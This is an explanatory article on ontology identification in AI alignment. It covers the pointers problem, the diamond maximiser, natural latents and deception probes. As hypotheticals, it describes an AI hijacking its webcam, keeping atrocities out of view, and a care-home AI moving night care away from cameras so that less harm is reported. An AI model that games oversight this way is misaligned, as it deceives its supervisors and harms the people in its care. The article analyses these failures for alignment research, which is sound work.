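# Ontology identification through interpretability: finding human concepts inside model activations

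## Why it is hard to point an AI at human values

Ontology identification is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The problem is to find the things a human goal refers to inside an AI's representation of the world, and to keep the goal linked to them as that representation changes. An ontology is the set of objects and properties in which a person or an AI describes the world. For example, molecules are part of a chemist's ontology but not a small child's. People state their goals in terms of happiness, harm or honesty, but an AI may predict the consequences of its actions in entirely different terms.

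Researchers first posed the problem for idealised agents with unlimited computing power. Today's AI systems are neural networks, and interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these networks, have built tools for finding human concepts there. To solve the original problem, these tools must do much more than find a part of the network that responds to the right word.

### Values that depend on unobserved things

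People and AIs both make predictions using a world model, an internal picture of how things are and what causes what. Some quantities in a world model are observed, but most are latent variables, which the model has to infer. For example, someone who sees a smiling face infers that the person is happy, but may be wrong because the smile could be a grimace. Studying the observations more closely does not always remove the uncertainty. Even an ideal reasoner could not determine the positions of a tree's atoms from a video of the tree.

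The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, built an account of human values on this fact. He treats a person as an ideal Bayesian agent, one who assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be and takes the action with the best expected result. The agent's world model is a network of causally linked variables $X$, and the agent chooses actions $A$ to maximise

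$$E[u(X) \mid do(A)]$$

where $u$ is a utility function, which gives a number for how good a state of affairs is, $do(A)$ means that the agent brings $A$ about and does not merely learn of it, and $E$ averages over everything the agent is unsure of. All of this is textbook decision theory. The trouble comes from the inputs to $u$, which are mostly latent variables. The agent acts on an estimate of its utility because an estimate is all it has, yet what it cares about is the true values of those variables. Someone may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily, and never find out.

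The agent also doesn't have to think about everything it values. To choose between two actions, it only needs to work out the difference in utility between them, so it can ignore anything neither action affects. This is why a person can value the happiness of strangers they will never meet or even think of. Human values therefore depend partly on things no human has ever estimated.

Wentworth's main example shows what goes wrong when an AI learns from the estimates. Suppose an AI shows a person snapshots of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One of two otherwise similar worlds has a genocide under way in a country that gets little attention. The snapshots look much the same, so the person ranks the two worlds about equally. Occasionally a snapshot includes a mass grave, most likely in a picture of a news broadcast, and the person ranks that world low. The rankings therefore record a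 dislike of mass graves in the news. An AI that optimises for high rankings does as well by keeping the killings out of the news as by preventing them.

One fix would be to have the AI describe its possible actions and let the person rank them, which Wentworth thinks would work for an ideal reasoner with an accurate world model and unlimited time. Real people cannot trace all the effects of an AI's actions, and their world models may give wrong predictions. Some actions may not fit into their world models at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one. Watching what people do instead of asking them does not solve the problem either. Behaviour depends only on a person's estimates, so it does not show where those estimates are wrong. It also does not show how much the person values the happiness of people their choices never affect.

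### When the referent is missing

Having the AI optimise the true values of the latent variables, instead of the human estimates, is a remedy only if true values exist. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. That person wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are. But if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to the variable, and actually satisfying the value has no clear meaning.

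Latent variables feel like pointers to real objects to the person whose model contains them, which is where the pointers problem gets its name. The problem is to say what in the world, or in another world model, corresponds to the latent variables that human values depend on. Wentworth adds that it is unclear what "correspond" means here, or how to turn the correspondence into an objective for an AI. Sometimes nothing will correspond. He is optimistic about other cases, such as the concept of a tree. It refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree yields information about others. An alien with a very different world model could discover the same pattern because it is useful for prediction.

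In the general case, an AI that adopts the human world model inherits its errors and predicts badly. If the AI uses a better model instead, that model may not define the variables that human values take as inputs. Designers can improve the AI's model, but they cannot choose the one humans use.

People can care about something that has no matching variable in an AI's model of the world. Abram Demski (2021) gives an everyday example in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*. People talk about depression as if it were a single hidden condition that causes a set of symptoms, but many psychologists believe it is only a cluster of phenomena that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI models these phenomena and their links in detail, without a variable for depression, and is meant to help people who can't hold that much detail in mind but want depression gone. Its knowledge ought to make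 it a better helper, but it has no quantity for depression that it could reduce. A bad solution would be to reduce the only related quantity it can find, which is people's belief that depression persists.

Demski also strengthens the ghost case, which is easy to dismiss as first stated because nobody has to worry about ghosts that do not exist. He supposes a society whose members justify honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by saying that these keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learned that ghosts do not exist, they might keep the rules and drop the explanation, drop every value that rested on it, or try to work out which values they would have held anyway. They would not trust their own first reaction. An AI that predicted that reaction and acted on it would settle a question that its users wanted to think about.

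Wentworth looks for a correspondence between two models, while Demski proposes a test based on people's own model. An AI tracks a variable that people care about if, according to their model, its estimates correlate robustly with the variable's true value. If the estimates only had to correlate with people's own estimates, the AI could pass by fooling them. The test also allows for deference, since a person may believe that an outstanding psychiatrist judges depression better than they do, and could come to believe the same of an AI. Most of the practical difficulty is in establishing the correlation when people cannot see the true value, and the test does not explain how to do that.

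### The diamond maximiser

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) argues in *Diamond maximizer* that the difficulty of aligning an AI cannot come only from human values being complicated and vague. In his thought experiment, the task is to write a program that, given vast computing power, would create as much diamond as is physically possible. Diamond can be defined exactly. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. Yudkowsky also specifies how to score a whole history of the universe, by adding up the time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way. He argues that nobody could write the program, even with the goal defined this exactly.

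Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* works through the attempts, starting with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its sensory inputs. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts those inputs, such as the stream of bits from a webcam. The designers know what the output means because it has the same format as the webcam's signal. But they know nothing about what happens inside the program, so even if it contains an atom-by-atom model of the planet, they have no rule for calculating the quantity of diamond from its internal states.

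They can therefore only give the agent a goal over its sense data, such as making the webcam show diamonds. The agent can meet that goal by seizing the webcam and feeding it pictures, which is far easier than making diamonds. Wentworth's mass graves example describes the same failure, with human eyes in place of the webcam.

Giving an AI a goal about diamonds themselves requires a way to find diamonds in its representation of the world. One approach discussed in the article is to fix that representation in advance. Suppose the AI can only consider universes made of classical atoms, in which carbon is an object of type 6. Its utility function can then count type-6 objects bonded to four other type-6 objects. This works until the AI meets evidence of nuclear physics. No permitted hypothesis then describes the real universe, so the best remaining explanation is a universe of classical atoms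 containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the AI's webcam. The AI then tries to make diamonds in the universe around that imaginary computer. A sensible agent would instead conclude that carbon atoms had always been six-proton nuclei and keep making diamonds. According to the article, no formula is known for this step, which it calls utility rebinding.

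According to the article, problems are likely to arise well before a discovery in physics, which is an extreme case. A practical AI would model aeroplanes as having wings and model atoms only when doing chemistry. It might at any time find a more efficient way to represent diamonds, and a goal that refers to the old representation would then refer to nothing.

The Arbital article's most hopeful suggestion is to make the AI's hypotheses readable. If the AI had to express them in a rich causal language of objects and categories, the best hypothesis might already contain diamond as a natural category, listed as, say, "Category #803,844", though someone would still have to pick it out. A program might search for a category that fits a description, such as things bonded to four similar things, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. The programmers might also find the category by inspecting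 the model, but the article warns that they might have to inspect it again after every change in its ontology. Letting the AI consult its programmers when in doubt has the same problem, because the AI would need a way to find programmers in its representation.

Even someone who could read the model perfectly might still have to decide what a concept should include. For example, an AI whose goal involves carbon has to settle, once it discovers neutrons, whether carbon-14 counts, since it forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but weighs more. Yudkowsky's definition covers this case, but few human concepts have such a definition. The article compares the problem to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, since someone could know all the facts about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about it.

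One commenter on the article called the problem an artefact of the toy example, which tempts people to write down a model of the world by hand and say which part of it is diamond. Nobody expects that to work for real goals. The commenter argued that an AI that learned what "programmer" means from language and perception could keep using the same learning mechanism after its model of physics changed, and its beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust along with its other beliefs. This objection is stronger now than when the commenter wrote it, because modern language models learn concepts from text and images without anyone typing in an ontology. But it doesn't solve the webcam problem, because an AI could still learn to connect the word "diamond" to either diamonds or pictures of diamonds, and its outputs would look the same as long as the two appear together in training. The commenter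 also granted that getting agents to care about things in the real world seemed to be a real problem.

### Looking inside a neural network

A neural network does not come with a list of categories. It processes an input in layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers called activations. Many researchers work from the hypothesis that a network encodes a concept as a direction, which is a fixed vector in the space of activations. How far the activations extend along that direction may then measure how strongly the concept is present.

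Researchers who know which concept they want can train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier that detects the concept from activations recorded on inputs with and without it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. People or other models usually name each feature by examining which inputs activate it. The result is something like the numbered list of categories that the Arbital article describes as desirable, except that researchers construct the list after the network is trained, and the network was never required to use those categories in its computation. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model runs, to strengthen or weaken a concept and observe how the model's behaviour changes.

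### Finding a variable and making a system care

Even if one of these tools finds the right variable, an AI may understand what people mean without acting on it. In the comments on Wentworth's post, one reader expected that a highly capable AI would understand very well what people mean by their words, and asked why that would not settle the matter. Wentworth replied with the example of an AI trained to maximise how often he presses a button. He promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what he means, but it would still hand over a design with harmful side effects, as long as he is unlikely to notice them before he presses the button.

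The commenter replied that this example combines two separate problems. The first is to find the variables in the AI's world model that match the human ones. The second, which the commenter suggested calling the motivation problem, is to make the AI care about a given function of those variables. An alien might agree completely with a human about what human happiness is and still be indifferent to it.

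Wentworth agreed that building a signal that rewards the right thing is not the same as building an AI that does the right thing. But he held that finding a matching variable takes more than the commenter allowed. Even if one exists somewhere in the AI, people have to know which variable it is, or have some other way to pick it out, before they can use it in training or as a goal.

The two disagree partly over how broadly to use the word "pointer", but the distinction matters a great deal for interpretability. A probe for honesty can be accurate on a model that has no tendency to be honest. It gives people a reading without changing the model's aims. Despite years of better language models, *the open problems of the ai alignment field and their cruxes* (Gunnar Zarncke, 2026) still lists the problem among the open questions of value learning. Zarncke compiled this overview with the help of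 language models, and some readers dispute it.

### What a working pointer needs

In a hypothetical case, an AI manages a care home. It draws up the rotas, schedules medication and decides which resident gets attention when. People care that residents do not come to harm, but the staff who supervise the AI see only written reports and camera footage.

Suppose that in a typical month ten residents come to harm and the staff learn of eight. One plan open to the AI adds night checks, after which five residents come to harm and the staff learn of four. Another moves night care into rooms without cameras and leaves the reports to the carers on duty. Ten residents still come to harm, but the staff learn of only two. If the staff reward the AI for reducing the harm they learn of, the second plan earns more reward. They would do better to use the AI's internal representation of harm to residents,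 either to set the reward or to direct the AI, but this works only if several things are true.

1. The network must contain such a representation. It may instead track bruises, sedative doses, missed meals and hours spent alone, with no single quantity that plays the part of harm, as in Demski's example of depression.

2. People must be able to locate it among everything else the network computes.

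3. What they locate must track whether residents are harmed. A quantity that tracks whether the staff would conclude from the reports and the footage that someone was harmed (a human simulator, in the usual term) will agree with it in every case the staff can check, and will come apart from it in the rooms without cameras.

4. The representation must affect what the AI does. A network can carry information about harm that plays no role in how it draws up the rota, and a probe would read it off all the same.

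5. There must be a way to make it a goal, so that the AI chooses plans because they lead to less harm. This is the commenter's motivation problem.

6. It must hold up under optimisation. Once the AI searches for plans that score low on represented harm, it may find some that lower the score and leave the residents no better off. A measurable quantity that stands in for the thing people value is called a proxy, and a direction in activation space is one as much as a staff report is.

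7. It must survive further learning. The AI may come to distinguish kinds of harm that the staff have no words for, or reorganise its picture of the residents altogether, and the direction that someone labelled "harm" last year may by then mean something else.

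## Whether neural networks form the concepts that human values refer to

The staff of the care home can use an AI's representation of harm only if the AI has one. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a conjecture about when AIs will form such representations without anyone arranging it. *Natural Abstraction*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, quotes the hypothesis from his 2021 post. The first part is that the physical world abstracts well, meaning that a short summary of a system usually captures everything about it that matters far away. The second part is that these summaries are natural, meaning that a wide variety of minds will learn to use roughly the same ones. Wentworth identifies these summaries with the high-level concepts that people already use.

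The case for the hypothesis starts from what a mind needs to predict. A mouse fleeing from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, and so would almost anything else in the room. The mouse doesn't need to know how each hair in the cat's coat moves, because those movements never affect it in a way it could foresee. Greater intelligence does not always change what a mind needs to know. Long after someone has imperfectly measured a box of gas, their best possible prediction of one particle's velocity is a probability distribution that depends on the energy of the gas. A superintelligence with the same measurements would also have to use energy, or something equivalent.

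If the hypothesis holds for the concepts in human values, capable AIs will tend to have those concepts by default, and researchers will still have to find and use them. If it fails, researchers may have to train AIs to think in human concepts. AIs may also fall in between, sharing many of the concepts people use to talk about values but having no simple representation of human values as a whole.

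### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) formalize the idea mathematically. They call a latent variable $\Lambda$ a natural latent over several observable parts of the world, $X_1, \dots, X_n$, if it meets two conditions.

The first condition is mediation. Given $\Lambda$, the parts are independent of one another:

$$P[X_1,\dots,X_n \mid \Lambda] = \prod_i P[X_i \mid \Lambda]$$

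$\Lambda$ accounts for everything the parts have in common, so someone who knows $\Lambda$ learns nothing more about one part by looking at another.

The second condition is redundancy. Each part on its own is enough to work out $\Lambda$, at least approximately:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain $\Lambda$ remains after someone has seen $X_i$, and $\epsilon$ is a small allowance for error.

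The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. A thermometer in any one region gives the temperature of the whole gas, so every region carries that information. Once the temperature is known, the exact state of the particles in one region doesn't help predict the state of those in a distant region.

### Two batches of coin flips

A biased coin illustrates the conditions. Suppose the coin's bias, its probability of landing heads, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Someone flips it 2,000 times. The first 1,000 flips are one part, $X_1$, and the next 1,000 are the other, $X_2$.

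A person who does not know the bias can use either batch to predict the other. If the first contains 700 heads, the second will probably contain about 700 as well. A person who already knows that the bias is 0.7 learns nothing about the second batch from the first, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly. It meets the redundancy condition approximately, because either batch gives an estimate of the bias accurate to about 0.03. The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent over the two batches. Wentworth and Lorell make this argument for a die rolled 1,000 times, and add that dividing the rolls into two batches of 500 gives much better error bounds than treating each roll separately.

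Other variables meet only one of the conditions. The complete record of the first batch is a mediator, since anyone who has it can learn nothing more about that batch from the second. But it is not redundant, because nobody could reconstruct it from the second batch. The median of a batch of coin flips shows only whether heads or tails came up more often. It is redundant, since both batches nearly always have the same median. But it is not a mediator, because a coin that came up heads more often could land heads 55% or 95% of the time, and looking at the first batch would still improve a forecast of the second.

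Wentworth and Lorell prove that any variable that mediates between the parts determines any variable that is redundant across them. A redundant variable can be worked out from either part alone, and the parts share information only through the mediator, so the mediator must contain the redundant variable too.

They work this out for the coin. A person who has seen one batch is still uncertain about the median of the other by 0.058 bits on average. Almost all of this comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, for which the median could go either way. These coins make up about 6% of the possibilities, and each contributes about one bit. According to the theorem, the uncertainty that remains about the median once the bias is known is at most

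$$\epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red} = 0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}$$

So someone who knows the bias can nearly always say which side came up more often, without seeing a single flip.

### Translating between two world models

The same theorem gives a condition for translating a concept from one world model into another. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world. Each uses a latent variable that fully explains what the two parts have in common, but their latents may be completely different. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

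One direction is immediate, because Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is redundant, so his determines hers. For the other direction, suppose that Bob has only memorised $X_1$. His copy is a mediator, so Alice's guarantee must cover this case, which requires that she can recover her latent from $X_1$ alone. Bob could instead have memorised $X_2$, so she must also be able to recover her latent from $X_2$ alone. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. In the coin example, Bob may have a list of the first 1,000 flips and no concept of bias, but Alice can still calculate the bias from his list.

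If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, this is a partial answer to the pointers problem. In Demski's example, an AI models the symptoms of depression in detail but has no variable for depression. If depression were a natural latent over a patient's state this month and next month, and the AI's variables explained everything the two months have in common, then those variables would contain all the information needed to calculate it, even if the AI had not formed the same concept.

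However, a natural latent need not exist for a given pair of parts, and Wentworth and Lorell's intuitive examples are mostly of things like gases and dice. The theorem also doesn't cover how hard the information is to extract. A well-encrypted message contains all the information in the original, yet nobody without the key can feasibly read it. Similarly, an AI's variables could determine how much harm a plan causes through a function so complicated that no probe could learn it. Critics raised this objection to Wentworth's earlier theorems. Wentworth agreed completely and said that his main work had become studying how abstractions are encoded.

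The theorem also does not pick out individual concepts. Suppose two parts of a rotating gear both reveal its speed and its temperature. The pair of speed and temperature may then be a natural latent. If so, the pair of temperature and speed multiplied by temperature is one too, because each pair can be calculated from the other. The hypothesis needs some further reason why minds would settle on speed, which people have a word for, rather than the product, which they don't. Anyone who hopes to find one direction per concept in a network needs such a reason too.

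The results also depend on how someone divides the world into parts. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of some point. If the parts are the positions of the two particles, they share information. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and under that description the shared information can vanish. Wentworth replies that the universe has a strongly preferred division, because causes act locally, and that no reasonable agent would use variables that mix distant patches of space. His critics doubted that this rules out the centre of mass, which is a reasonable thing to track.

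Critics objected that Wentworth's earlier theorems held only for infinite collections of variables, and so did not apply to finite collections such as windows. That objection is weaker now, because the 2025 theorem needs only two parts and has explicit error bounds, as in the coin example.

Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that AIs will often form natural latents. A system that predicts some observations from others, and can carry only limited information between them, should tend to keep the smallest variable that is sufficient for the prediction. A natural latent, where one exists, is that variable. The argument is plausible, but showing that AIs actually form natural latents requires evidence from real networks.

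### Whether different networks agree

The best-known evidence comes from comparing networks with each other. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that AI models become more alike internally as they become more capable, even if their designs and kinds of training data differ. They suggested that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), they tested this by checking whether data points that are close together in one model are also close together in another. For example, if a vision model represents pictures of two scenes similarly, a language model should represent descriptions of those scenes similarly too.

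Researchers have since argued about what converges. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the representations are converging towards. Researchers disagree partly because they measure similarity in different ways. One common measure counts how many of each item's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Another, centred kernel alignment, compares the similarities between all pairs of items, so it depends on the overall layout.

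*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposed a weaker, "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which only local neighbourhoods converge. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), this was because the overlap between neighbours still grew with model size after a statistical correction, while most of the growth in centred kernel alignment disappeared. Shi and colleagues show that the correction, which adjusts a maximum taken over many layers, can itself cause this disappearance, and they conclude that global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that convergence extends to the global structure of relations between items, for both video and still images, but is much weaker when the test requires the distances to match.

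Larger models tend to agree on which things are similar, but agree less on how similar they are. This is some evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, but two models could agree on which scenes are most similar to each other without either having a separate variable for whether anyone in a scene is suffering. The agreement may also come partly from the training data, since people chose what to photograph and write about.

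*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that most of this research concerns static images and text, and that researchers have hardly studied models that predict how a situation changes in response to actions. An AI that makes plans for a care home needs such a model. Convergence also sometimes fails even in simple settings. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found in 2023 that small networks trained on a group theory task learned different representations, in different orders, although they had the same architecture and saw the same data in the same order.

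It is also unclear what would refute the hypothesis, because there is no agreed list of the systems it covers. Sceptics such as Alfred Harwood, in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), dispute that a wide variety of systems converge on the same concepts. But if someone produces two systems that use different concepts, a defender can answer that the hypothesis covers only most systems, or only those that face the same environment.

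### Comparing networks with people

Agreement between networks would be of little use if the concepts they shared were unlike human ones. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people directly in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*. They used three models from the openly available Pythia family, with 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. For each everyday concept, such as "cat", they generated 400 sentences about it and 1,000 about other things. They then tested how well each neuron's activation alone distinguished the two sets, and called the neurons that did so "experts" for the concept.

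Two concepts count as similar for the model if they share many experts. The researchers compared this measure with human ratings for 1,000 pairs of words and found correlations of 0.70 for the smallest model, 0.77 for the middle one and 0.79 for the largest. Human raters correlate with one another at 0.84, so the two larger models came close to the level of agreement between people. Earlier work had mostly compared the vectors that models assign to single words, and the correlation by that method never exceeded 0.25. A model's concepts can therefore seem unlike human ones because researchers measured them badly.

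The models also seem to sort concepts into categories much as people do. In the largest model, "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" share a set of experts, and 42% of these are also experts for "animal". The figure was 76% for sports and always below 15% in the control comparisons.

These results are strong for dogs and vegetables, but they do not cover harm or fairness. Matching similarity ratings also show only that the model treats two concepts as about as similar as people do. They do not show that it draws the boundary of either concept where people would.

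Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, asked whether a learner that judges similarity as people do will learn human values faster and do less harm while learning. For example, after a penalty for stealing candy, a robot that learns this way should avoid other actions that people find harmful in similar ways, without having to try each one first.

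Researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People scored the morality of each action from 0 to 100 and judged how similar the actions were to one another. The researchers then measured the same similarities in language models. For 16 models, they calculated similarity from the vectors the models assign to the descriptions, and they asked four GPT models to rate how related each pair was.

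A simple learning algorithm received one of these tables and had to learn the human scores by trial and error. It made 1,000 choices, each from a small random selection of actions, and after each choice it received the chosen action's human score with a little noise added. Only 25 of the actions were available in this phase. Afterwards, the algorithm chose among the other 25 without feedback.

The closer a table was to the human one, the higher the algorithm scored in both phases and the fewer actions it chose that people had rated below 50. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten different ratings, including honesty and fairness, and found the same pattern with one exception. Human-like similarities gave no significant advantage in predicting how difficult people would find unfamiliar actions, perhaps because difficulty varies so much from person to person. As a control, the researchers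 rewarded the algorithm for the number of characters in a description. Human-like similarities were not the best choice for that task, so their advantage does not extend to every task.

In a simulation with artificial scores, the researchers also corrupted the table of similarities step by step. Past a certain point, an algorithm that relied on the table did worse than one that ignored similarity. A learner whose picture of the world differs enough from a human's generalises wrongly from its feedback.

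The study supports a modest version of the hopeful view: people can teach their values from few examples to a system that already represents the world roughly as they do. It does not show that any of the language models had a variable for morality, because the algorithm learned the scores separately, on top of the similarities. The scores were also averages of what English-speaking internet users in the United States thought of one-line descriptions, so the experiment could not distinguish actions that are harmful from actions that people judge to be harmful. Wynn and colleagues describe human-like representations as helpful but not sufficient.

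### Trees, chairs and harm

Harm is less obviously a recurring pattern in the world than a tree, Wentworth's example. In the care home, a fall, an overdose, a night of neglect and a humiliating remark can all harm a resident, but studying the fall in detail would not help anyone predict the remark. These events may belong to one category only because people mind them.

Even some physical objects raise the problem. A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post by someone working through Wentworth and Lorell's theory, doubted that "chair" is a natural abstraction. Stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on each. A mind with no interest in sitting would have less reason to group them.

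The post's main criticism is that the theory has been applied to very few kinds of concept. Wentworth and Lorell repeatedly use gases, dogs, trees, teacups and biased coins as examples, and very rarely discuss friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. Yet the fuzzy concepts matter most for alignment. The post proposes test cases ranging from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness, and calls for carefully constructing the latent for each instead of assuming that one exists. Some familiar concepts fit the definition awkwardly. A rug, a jumper and a bottle on the floor make three objects, and the redundancy condition seems to require that the number three be recoverable from any one of them, but nobody could recover it that way.

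Commenters on the post discussed when the concept of honesty applies. One gave the example of ant traps, which deceive ants into carrying poison home as food, though hardly anyone would call the person who sets the trap dishonest. The commenter suspected that honesty applies only to communication, and that people don't regard ants as agents they communicate with. For the same reason, a superintelligent AI might have exactly the human concept of honesty and not apply it to humans. Another commenter observed that an ambush in war is deceptive but not clearly dishonest, whereas luring soldiers into a trap with a white flag is. A third suggested that "dishonest" already implies that the behaviour is bad, so people hesitate to use it for deception they approve of. If so, knowing who misled whom isn't enough to fully determine where the concept applies.

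Other critics argue that love and humour may be natural concepts only for creatures with human brains. The way people would revise their values after reflection may also depend on human brains, in which case an AI could share a concept with people today but extend it to new cases differently. Another worry is that a definition of natural concepts loose enough to include windows may also include a vast number of other abstractions. A mind's architecture, training and goals would then determine which of them it pays attention to.

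Defenders have a good reply to part of this. Humans are influential, so what they care about has effects all over the world. A concept that would otherwise be unnatural can become natural because powerful agents act on it. People build hospitals, pass laws, sue one another and move their parents out of care homes because of harm. An AI that has to predict any of these actions benefits from a concept of harm, even if it is indifferent to harm.

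The reply is stronger for language models. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, a companion post to the *Test Suite*, stresses that latents belong to a particular environment. Aliens who had just landed on Earth might have no human concepts, and would acquire them only by observing what people observe. Language models have mostly observed human writing and human feedback, not the physical world. Harm comes up very often in that material, so it would be strange if a capable model had no representation of it.

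This reply is right that complaints, inspection reports and court cases each reveal something they have in common, but that may be what people found out about and objected to, rather than harm itself. Harm that nobody noticed leaves no trace in any of these records. A natural latent over human writing could therefore be judged harm, which is the same substitution as in Wentworth's example of the mass graves. The definition of a natural latent does not settle whether networks make that substitution, so experiments are needed to find out.

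Wentworth has considered a scenario in which networks share human concepts (natural abstractions), so developers can get an AI that wants what people want simply by rewarding good behaviour and fixing problems as they arise. He gave this roughly a 10% chance of working, although he expected networks to share the concepts.

His critics also worried that he had developed so much theory with no major experiment, since the hypothesis is about the actual world. Wentworth answered that he had run some simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, and that he was trying to get to the right answer quickly, not to assemble a proof that would convince outsiders. Much of the relevant evidence has come from interpretability researchers and cognitive scientists who were not specifically testing his theory. Overall, the evidence makes a fairly strong case that language models have human-like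 concepts of ordinary objects. The case is weaker for the concepts in human values, and rests more on what the models have read than on what the world is like.

### Concepts that people have no word for

An AI can also form concepts that people lack. John Hewitt and his collaborators expect this to become common. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of two papers from 2025, they argue that existing human vocabulary is inadequate for describing what models learn from trillions of words of text and many rounds of further training. They propose adding new words to the model's vocabulary, a method they call neologism learning.

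A language model represents each word it reads as a vector. The researchers freeze the model and add one new word with its own vector. They adjust only that vector until the model answers instructions containing the new word with responses like those in a chosen set of examples. The new word then stands for whatever the examples have in common, as the model represents it. Because it behaves like a word, the researchers can also ask the model what the new word means.

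In an early experiment, the examples for the new word were all terse, single-sentence answers. The researchers asked the model, Gemma-3-4B, for synonyms of the word, hoping for something like "short" or "concise". One synonym it gave was "lack", which they took for a failure until they tested it. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe and requested "a lack answer", the model listed the ingredients in a few clipped words and told them to repeat. Asking for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same terse tone. "Lack" also had some effect on Gemini-2.5-Pro, a different and much larger model, which cut its recipe down to a few short instructions.

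Hewitt and his collaborators call such a word a machine-only synonym. They test a model's description of a new word by replacing the word with the description and checking whether the behaviour stays the same. This is a better test than whether the description sounds right to a person, since a person would have rejected "lack". Models can also give longer descriptions. After training a word on incorrect answers, the researchers got Gemma to describe it as standing for a complete lack of understanding of the question.

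A writing style is very different from a concept that describes the world, and the researchers say they do not yet know under what conditions the method works. Still, the example shows how a model can group things by a quality that people would not have named, and that the nearest English phrase would describe slightly wrong. In the care home, the AI might distinguish two kinds of distress that the staff lump together, only one of which passes by morning. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also applies when the AI makes a distinction that the staff do not. If the distinction is a natural latent over things the staff also observe and can fully explain, they could in principle express it in their own terms. Otherwise they have no such guarantee, and they might never think to ask about it.

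## How probes and sparse autoencoders locate a concept

Even if a network represents a concept, people have to find that representation among everything else the network computes. Interpretability researchers have studied this problem closely for deception, partly because people value honesty and because an AI that lies about what it is doing could defeat other ways of checking it. Deception is also convenient to study because researchers can tell a model to lie.

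Researchers usually say that a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, so an honest mistake does not count. Because they cannot observe a model's beliefs directly, in practice they take it to believe whatever it says consistently when it has no incentive to lie.

### Fitting a probe

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a well-known deception probe for *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

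The training examples come in pairs. The model's reply is the same factual statement in both, but the instruction before it tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one and a deceptive person in the other. Since the replies are identical, any difference between their activations must come from the instructions.

The researchers run the model on every example and record one layer's activations at each token (a word or part of a word) of the reply. They leave out the last five tokens because a probe trained on them could learn to detect false statements instead of an intention to deceive. For example, a sentence that begins "The blue whale is the" is not yet true or false, but by the end the model has processed "largest" or "smallest".

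What remains is to find a direction that separates the two groups. The simplest method takes the difference between their average activations. If $h_i$ is the activation vector for example $i$, and the label $y_i$ is 1 for deceptive examples and 0 for honest ones, the direction is

$$w = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=0} h_i$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of deceptive and honest examples. The score of a new activation vector $h$ is $w^\top h$, the sum of the products of their matching entries. The probe flags the vector as deceptive if the score is above a chosen threshold.

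Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability:

$$P(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the direction $w$ and the constant $b$ to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of deception that the probe assigns to example $i$. The sum is large when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong label, and the last term penalizes large weights. The difference of means depends only on the centre of each group, whereas logistic regression also accounts for how the examples spread around it.

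### A probe in two dimensions

Real activation vectors contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the methods differ. Suppose two honest replies have activations (1, 0) and (3, 2), and two deceptive replies have (1, 2) and (3, 4).

The honest replies average (2, 1) and the deceptive ones average (2, 3), so the difference of means is (0, 2). The first number doesn't affect a reply's score along this direction because it is the same in both averages. The honest replies score 0 and 4, and the deceptive replies score 4 and 8. One honest reply and one deceptive reply both score 4, which is also the threshold halfway between the average scores, so the probe cannot separate them.

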